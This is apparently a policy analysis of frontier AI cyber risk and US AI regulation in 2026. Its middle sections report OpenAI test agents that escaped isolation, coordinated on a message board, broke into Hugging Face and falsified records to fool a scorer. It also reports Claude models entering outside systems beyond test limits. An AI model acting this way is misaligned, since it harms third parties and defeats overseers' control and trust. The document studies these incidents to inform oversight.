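The adaptation buffer is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. Defenders can use this time to prepare. The capability can become widely available through theft, a closed model with weak safeguards, or the release of an open-weight model with the same ability. The release of an open-weight model is the easiest of these to measure.

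AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's October analysis give these estimates of the lag in hacking:

| Tester | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Those released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, tests of single skills | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Almost 7 months |
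| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6–7 months |

If the buffer for Mythos Preview lasted six or seven months from 7 April, it ended between early October and early November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate came from comparisons with older models and might not hold for such a large jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend and open-weight models kept following the old trend six or seven months behind, they would need 13 or 14 months to match it, and the buffer would last until May or June 2027.

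Tests from the summer supported the longer estimate. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 32% on a benchmark of real browser flaws run by British and American government testers, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Moonshot's next model improved on K3 so much within about three months that the shorter estimate now looks more plausible.

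Seven months is far too short to fix all the serious flaws Mythos Preview has found, though each takes only two weeks on average to patch. In May Anthropic projected that it had found nearly 3,900 of them in open-source code. At the rate recorded in the ledger up to September, about 40 fixes a month, repairing them all would take eight years. Based on the dashboard's higher count, it would take almost four.

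Many defenders also couldn't use the buffer directly. Hospitals outside Glasswing, for example, had no access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5's safeguards later blocked much security work as well as attacks. Such organisations depended on their software suppliers to find the flaws and send updates.

Open-weight models can help here, as their defenders argue in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. They are also cheap. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated attack cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Low prices help attackers too. The same article reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

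### Moonshot's attempt to limit its model

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, to make it less useful to attackers. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

The cut took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. Measured by the odds of success, which suits scores near 100% better, it took away a little over a quarter of the gain. Moonshot released the two models 99 days apart, so the cut equals roughly 16 to 27 days of the company's own progress.

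This rough estimate from a single test suggests that filtering the training data lengthens the buffer by weeks. The effect is probably no larger because much of hacking is good programming, as Anthropic said in explaining Mythos Preview's abilities, and no developer wants to remove that. Someone with the parameters could also try to train the missing material back in. Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November, 12 days after launching the model. Waiting another month would have given defenders about as much time as the filtering did, and they could have used the full model in the meantime.

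### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. A software flaw is a mistake in a particular program, but a weakness in a cryptographic method can affect every program that uses it, and repairing the weakness may mean replacing the method everywhere.

In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) said that neither result affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the attack on HAWK by running the code, while the AES result needed more expert attention.

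The findings announced on 5 December are more serious because they concern cryptography that people rely on now. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

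Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomingbit relayed in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted after the July results, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving to new cryptography in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models acquired the same ability six or seven months after the statement, that would be in June or July 2027. These models may take longer, since the companies used unreleased ones, but many banks and governments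 will also take longer than the two companies to replace their cryptography.

### What one company's restraint achieved

People who prefer voluntary measures can reasonably count the Mythos case as a success. No law made Anthropic hold the model back. California's SB 53 doesn't ban risky releases, and the European Commission could not restrict a model until August. Anthropic recognised the danger before any regulator could have, and within weeks its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. OpenAI later restricted a model of its own, and the public data do not show a disaster.

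The same facts can also be read as showing that the public's safety depended on one company's choice. Anthropic decided who received the model, and its launch partners were mostly large American companies. Less than three weeks after saying that nobody had adequate safeguards, it decided that its own had become adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long delay more expensive. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do this work. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, went further and urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

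Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos created a delay of several months, during which Mozilla and others fixed hundreds of flaws. Some think that neither voluntary nor compulsory restriction matters much any more. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had caught up with Mythos. Uren underrates the delay but is right that such models limit what any national rule can do. American law could require every domestic developer to do what Anthropic did, with an outside judge of the safeguards, but the delay would still end when a company such as Z.ai or Moonshot published a model of similar ability.

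## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face

Anthropic restricted who outside the company could use Mythos Preview. Three months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. An agent is a model that can use software and take actions by itself.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the models without all the safeguards of its public products because it was testing what they could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an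 internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

From 8 July the agents communicated through a message board they had improvised, and they reached the internet. By 11 July they were running code on the servers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and later recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). The agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently related to the test, as well as a database, internal passwords and keys, and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to software it had shipped.

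In a separate event between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI said neither event affected its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI, its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified the company. The California Attorney General's complaint says instead that OpenAI claimed to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. On either account, OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the attack on 21 July, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident",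 according to Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the leaders in charge of the repair did not know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs.

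### Similar incidents at Anthropic and in a British test

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search missed some records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of what models wrote and did, and found no other case as serious.

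Claude did not have to break out in these cases, because a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. An outside firm had built the tests, and the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, and one in a British test, partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

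The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. The model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Fixing OpenAI's test environment would therefore not solve the whole problem, since some models will act outside their task when they already have internet access.

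### METR's investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the only detailed outside inquiry into the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They interviewed nine researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

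The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A few agents refused. Many others wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks. The agents on the board soon worked out how to produce the hidden data by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't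 check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

In its first account, OpenAI described Hugging Face as a likely source of answers, The Record reported. If agents looked only for answers, a company could protect others by keeping the answers off the internet, but agents trying to learn how a test works might target any outside system that could hold that information.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But they tried to falsify their own records, and at least 96 transcripts contained false entries. Their stated purpose was to fool the scorer, and all the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests.

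OpenAI had set the inquiry's dates and limited it to seven questions. METR could not examine the takeover of OpenAI's own computers, how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. The three people conducting the inquiry had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

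The quality of the evidence depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. METR had only about 285 transcripts for the first two visits. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied about a thousand more. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

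### What the incident shows about timing

Before July, people on both sides mostly discussed loss of control as a future risk. Hundreds of agents have now acted against OpenAI's wishes for days without its knowledge, and harmed Hugging Face. This shows that such an event can happen with the models of 2026, but it is weaker evidence of when a catastrophic one might happen.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR found no sign of a lasting plan against people. The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended and the agents had found little about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. In AI 2027, by contrast, the AI systems that kill humanity have hidden goals. The incident supports that scenario's assumption that many agents can work together outside their developer's control, but not its assumption about the goals they would have.

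The break-in also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a model can do little harm until somebody gives it power, since nobody gave these agents power over Hugging Face.

They could reply that ordinary precautions would have worked. OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. It also calculated that its current monitoring, which scans the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These findings suggest that OpenAI failed to use known methods, a mistake a company can correct quickly.

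Both figures are probably optimistic. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different. A hundredfold reduction would also be less reassuring when agents can recruit each other. A single agent started the main message board, and one such agent among tens of thousands is enough to involve hundreds of others.

Whether a later incident does more damage depends partly on the agents' abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training.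 They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If good monitoring or training had kept the risk low, it might stay low as models improved. Low risk that depends on a model's limited ability may not last, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model. The October review is fairly weak evidence, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. Still, the July incident supports the same conclusion. The agents got in each other's way and misunderstood the test, and these mistakes probably limited the damage more than OpenAI's precautions did.

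Before the break-in, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had documented dozens of smaller incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. This gives some support to people who would wait for evidence before regulating, because it suggests that small failures come before large ones. But OpenAI had its own warnings in May and continued testing.

### Binding rules or disclosure and liability

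OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Supporters of binding rules on internal testing can point out that OpenAI already had monitoring that might have caught the agents but had not applied it to these tests. Extra safeguards take up a developer's time and computing power, while outsiders bear much of the damage when safeguards are missing. Governments often require precautions in such cases instead of leaving them to the company.

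Those who prefer lighter rules can point out that OpenAI disclosed its role a day after linking its agents to the break-in, brought in outside investigators and paused some training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August, and OpenAI said the response had caused significant cost and delay. The damage was limited, and Hugging Face could seek compensation. A strict law might have made OpenAI less willing to open its records. METR had the same worry about discouraging companies.

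This is a good argument for protecting companies that report incidents promptly, but a company can only report incidents it knows about. OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents began running code at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Without a duty to monitor tests, companies that monitor less carefully will find and report fewer incidents.

Liability has a similar weakness. Compensation is based on the damage done, so a company pays little for a near miss, and after a catastrophe it might be unable to pay. A duty to monitor dangerous tests and report escapes would address both problems at fairly low cost, and the evidence from July supports this duty better than it supports requiring a licence for every test. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent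 researchers. In September, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) addressed how to anticipate further incidents.

### What California's suit can reach

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under two laws that were not written for AI. One bans unfair and misleading business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which here means conduct that endangers the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

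The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls, and that its agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number doesn't show how serious the other incidents were. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

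The suit shows that a state can use existing law against a company for what happens in an internal test, even if nobody was hurt and the model was never for sale. If the state wins, the court could order penalties and better safeguards. That goes further than SB 53, which did not cover the attack.

But the state acted four months after the event, and a court may take years to decide. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so investigators may not be able to get the evidence they need with their existing powers. The claim about misleading statements also depends on OpenAI having made promises, so a company that had made none would face only the nuisance claim.

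OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is partly an argument for legislation. Anthropic's models also entered outside systems, but a court order would bind only OpenAI, whereas a statute could set the same standard for both companies.

### The gap before release

Most rules for frontier models apply when a company sells or publishes a model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so such rules would not have covered it. The same gap could hamper the formal investigations the European Commission is reportedly preparing. Criminal hacking laws usually depend on a person's intent, and nobody appears to have intended this attack.

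Some rules cover companies' internal activities, such as SB 53's requirement for confidential risk summaries and the White House accord's terms on internal controls. Neither would have required OpenAI to stop the tests when the first signs appeared.

OpenAI's new internal policy suggests what a binding rule might contain. The company now monitors the written reasoning in every training run and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI can drop this policy whenever it likes. Legislators could make the duty to monitor and pause permanent, but they should probably leave the method open, because future models may not write down their reasoning in a form that people can check.

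Such a rule would need a trigger that works before release, when a model has no customers or sales, and training compute is one that does. OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold that covered one would probably have covered both. But it would not have identified the riskiest runs, because the agents that drove the incident used exceptionally large amounts of inference compute, which training thresholds don't measure. The duty to monitor would therefore have to cover every test of a model above the threshold.

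## Federal policy in the United States, 2023 to 2026

From October 2023 to January 2025, a federal rule covered large AI models before their release. President Biden created it by executive order, and President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. The Trump administration has since relied mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation and has tried to stop states from regulating them. Members of Congress have drafted stricter bills, but none had passed Congress by 5 December 2026.

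### The reporting rule of 2023

Biden's first step was to get promises from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July 2023 they told the White House that they would have their models tested internally and by outsiders before release. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, made the same promise in September.

Executive Order 14110 then legally required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the work, how it protected the model from theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

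A cluster just large enough to report, running at 40% of its peak speed, would reach the general model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A hundred H100s, which a start-up or a large university could afford, would cross the threshold for biological models in the same time. The order set this threshold a thousand times lower because a small, specialised biological model might be dangerous. The general threshold was about five times the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, the leading model of the time, so the order targeted the next generation of models.

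The reporting duty had a weak legal foundation. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. Critics thought this stretched the law, because most of the models were commercial products. In September 2024 BIS, which also runs the chip controls, proposed a regulation to require quarterly reports. It estimated that these would take the covered companies a total of about 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two or three people. BIS never finished the regulation.

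Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, which the 2024 Republican platform said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Much of the order concerned subjects other than the reporting rule, including discrimination, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. Trump revoked all of it at once, so the revocation is poor evidence that the reporting rule was a burden. There is also no good public evidence that the rule worked, because the government didn't publish the companies' reports.

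### The turn to a light approach

Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance explained the new policy at an international summit in Paris. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* describes his call for less attention to AI's dangers and more to its opportunities. Corporate Knights' *Paris summit shows that progress on AI governance doesn’t depend on U.S.* quotes his warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Nearly 60 countries signed the summit's non-binding declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

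The AI Action Plan followed in July. It came after more than 10,000 public comments and had three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and global influence, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI action plan*. It called for removing rules that slow AI down, but also for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. That work went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. By June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to let CAISI review their models.

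The administration therefore shared some of its predecessor's concerns about weapons and hacking. It differed mainly in leaving companies free to refuse a review.

### The attempts to stop state laws

States were writing their own AI rules while the federal government withdrew its rule. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill, without adding federal safety rules to replace those laws. More than 100 organisations, officials and experts opposed the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

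The opposition was weaker than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, had agreed on a weaker five-year version with a Republican critic, Marsha Blackburn. When she withdrew her support, the ban was clearly going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. He said in September that the idea would return.

Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft a national law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI.

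A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a federal regulation that Congress has authorised. Through the order, the administration could only threaten states with lawsuits and loss of funding, and those threats had limited effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois has since enacted a similar law. Colorado did replace its law on AI discrimination, which the order had singled out, with a narrower one in May 2026. But businesses in Colorado were already campaigning against the old law before the order, so it is unclear how much the federal pressure mattered.

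In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objected that they dealt with AI's effects while ignoring who controls it. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler wrote that this approach would leave accountability voluntary.

### The argument from the race with China

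The administration's main reason for avoiding strict rules is that they could let China win. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. In March, two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had warned that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and had asked the government to override state laws. Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also pressed for national rules that would limit state regulation.

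The argument holds only if the rules slow American developers noticeably and the delay matters more than the harm the rules prevent. How much a rule slows developers depends heavily on what it requires.

Suppose a developer must permanently devote a tenth of its computing power to safety tests. If the product of training compute and efficiency grows about fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier calculation of China's lag, the developer falls behind by

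ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 15 = 0.039 years

or about two weeks. A rule that took 2% of its computing power would cost less than three days. The public lead over China's best open-weight model is about three months, so neither rule would come close to losing it. Reporting of the kind Biden required would cost even less.

A delay before release could matter more. A 30-day government review of every new model would take a month off the public lead. The delays wouldn't add up as long as the company could train its next model during the review. Chinese developers who distill American models would also have to wait for the release, so part of the delay would fall on them. The public lead also differs from the lead in what each country has built, since the American company and the government would already have the model.

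The argument is much stronger against a domestic cap on training or a power to block models indefinitely. An American developer that had to stop for a year would lose its entire lead if Chinese developers continued. Many supporters of a cap therefore want an international one.

Supporters of rules also point out that security requirements can protect a lead by making models harder to steal, and that Chinese developers face their own government's controls. The administration's chip policy also fits poorly with its argument. IFP estimated that unlimited sales of H200 chips would cut America's advantage in new computing power at least threefold. By the formula above, that would shorten the American lead by about five months, far more than safety tests would. The policy Trump approved allowed fewer sales than that, but still many.

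Those who fear losing the race have a better argument when they object to many states' rules adding up. One state's reporting rule may take a developer a few days to follow, but 50 states could write 50 definitions of a dangerous model, and lawyers could spend years arguing over them. Nobody has published a good estimate of the total cost. This argument supports one national law, but it doesn't justify the 2025 ban, which would have left frontier developers with no AI law to follow.

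### Voluntary reviews and a compulsory suspension

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview made hacking a federal concern. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allows developers to submit new models to the government and give it exclusive access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

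This threshold is based on capability, while the one in Biden's order was based on compute. It fits the danger better because it covers any model that is good at something that worries the government, however little compute it took to train. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to tune models to them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are sensible. The government sees only the models that developers choose to submit. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the federal approach of that summer as voluntary and focused on security and adoption.

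Ten days after the order, Anthropic suspended two models because of the federal export-control directive, which still allowed certain trusted partners access. The government could therefore stop a release even under a light approach to regulation. Export law is an awkward tool for this because Congress wrote it to control what foreigners receive. Companies can hardly predict when the government will use it. A law on frontier models could set out the grounds for a suspension and a way to appeal.

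### The Great American AI Act

Two days after the June order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, with four other House members, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formally introducing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the main terms.

The draft would apply its main safety duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. They would have to publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they respond to serious incidents. The framework would also have to cover risks from a company's internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The revenue threshold and the casualty and dollar-damage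 thresholds that define a catastrophic risk match those in California's SB 53.

Developers that broke these requirements could owe up to $1 million a day. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so a month-long breach could cost 30 times as much under the federal draft if a California court treated it as a single violation. The European Union's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, which would take more than four years of daily federal fines to reach.

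In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office listed two California laws that the draft would wholly or partly override, one on publishing summaries of training data and one on watermarks. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, which would cover transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection.

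Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces.

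On frontier safety the states would lose less than this suggests, because the federal duties closely resemble those already in state law. The greater loss would be their ability to respond to new problems. SB 53 didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, and under the draft California could not fix that omission itself until the three years were over, which would be in 2030 if the law took effect in early 2027. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the most important developments would come before then, while on Ege Erdil's slower forecast three years would matter much less.

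The draft would probably not affect California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the suit relies on general laws about business practices and public nuisance, which don't specifically regulate AI development.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's proposal

By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced in the House in July. One of the strictest proposals, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the creation of artificial superintelligence.

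The most important talks were in the Senate, among John Thune, the Republican majority leader, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides.

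Under a duty of care, a court can ask what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge of the time, so the law needn't list tests that may soon be out of date. But a company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had the same strength and weakness. The Senate draft would go further by letting officials stop a release, and it would also override state AI laws.

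The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. If developers ran the tests themselves, the government would decide whether to block a model based largely on evidence from the company it was meant to restrain.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

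| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | Senate draft (September) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Federal auditing standards, which states could help enforce | Klobuchar wants government experts to verify and test models; the senators had not agreed who would run the tests | Evaluators would need no licence |
| Unsafe models | Developers publish their own risk thresholds; fines of up to $1 million a day | Government could block a release, and the company could go to court | Government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
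| State laws | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some state laws |

The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft both involve the courts, but they differ on whether a company could sell a model during a case. Under the Senate draft, a blocked model could stay off the market while the company sued, so a mistaken block could cost the company sales for as long as the case lasted. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could keep selling until the government persuaded a judge, so a dangerous model could stay in use during that time.

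The difference is even greater for an open-weight model, because the government would have to prove its case before release, and the word "imminent" makes that difficult. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biological safeguards because they couldn't rule out a danger, but that kind of evidence might not convince a judge that a catastrophe was about to happen.

A reasonable argument for Anthropic's version is that officials who can block a model without first proving anything might favour some companies over others, or keep safe models off the market because nobody blames them for being cautious. The June suspension showed how suddenly the government can act. A compromise would be to let officials block a model for a short fixed period, after which they would have to persuade a court to extend the block.

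### The accord of 29 September 2026

The administration preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and Trump signed an order the same day directing federal agencies to use it (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

The accord calls for four layers of oversight, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Such layers are meant to catch each other's mistakes. If the engineers running a test leave an internet connection open, the company's monitoring staff may notice. If they don't, an outside auditor may find the weakness later and tell the board. Banks manage risk in a similar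 way, but they also answer to government supervisors who can punish them.

The accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does mention future "laws or regulations", so the administration left stricter rules possible, as Basu noted. But on the day of the signing, opponents in Congress blocked a bill to require reviews. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

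All six companies in the new accord except SpaceX had already signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft also signed them but are not part of the new accord. The 2023 commitments included outside testing before release, but they did not prevent the events of July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models internally. The new accord addresses that problem more directly because it covers a company's internal controls.

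In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

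The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can begin by studying how a company works, but can't judge whether it meets the standards until they are finished. The standards will matter more than the hiring deadline. An auditor can check a specific requirement, such as that a company monitor its agents during dangerous tests, but almost any company could pass if the standards require only "robust" controls.

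### Self-policing and its critics

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

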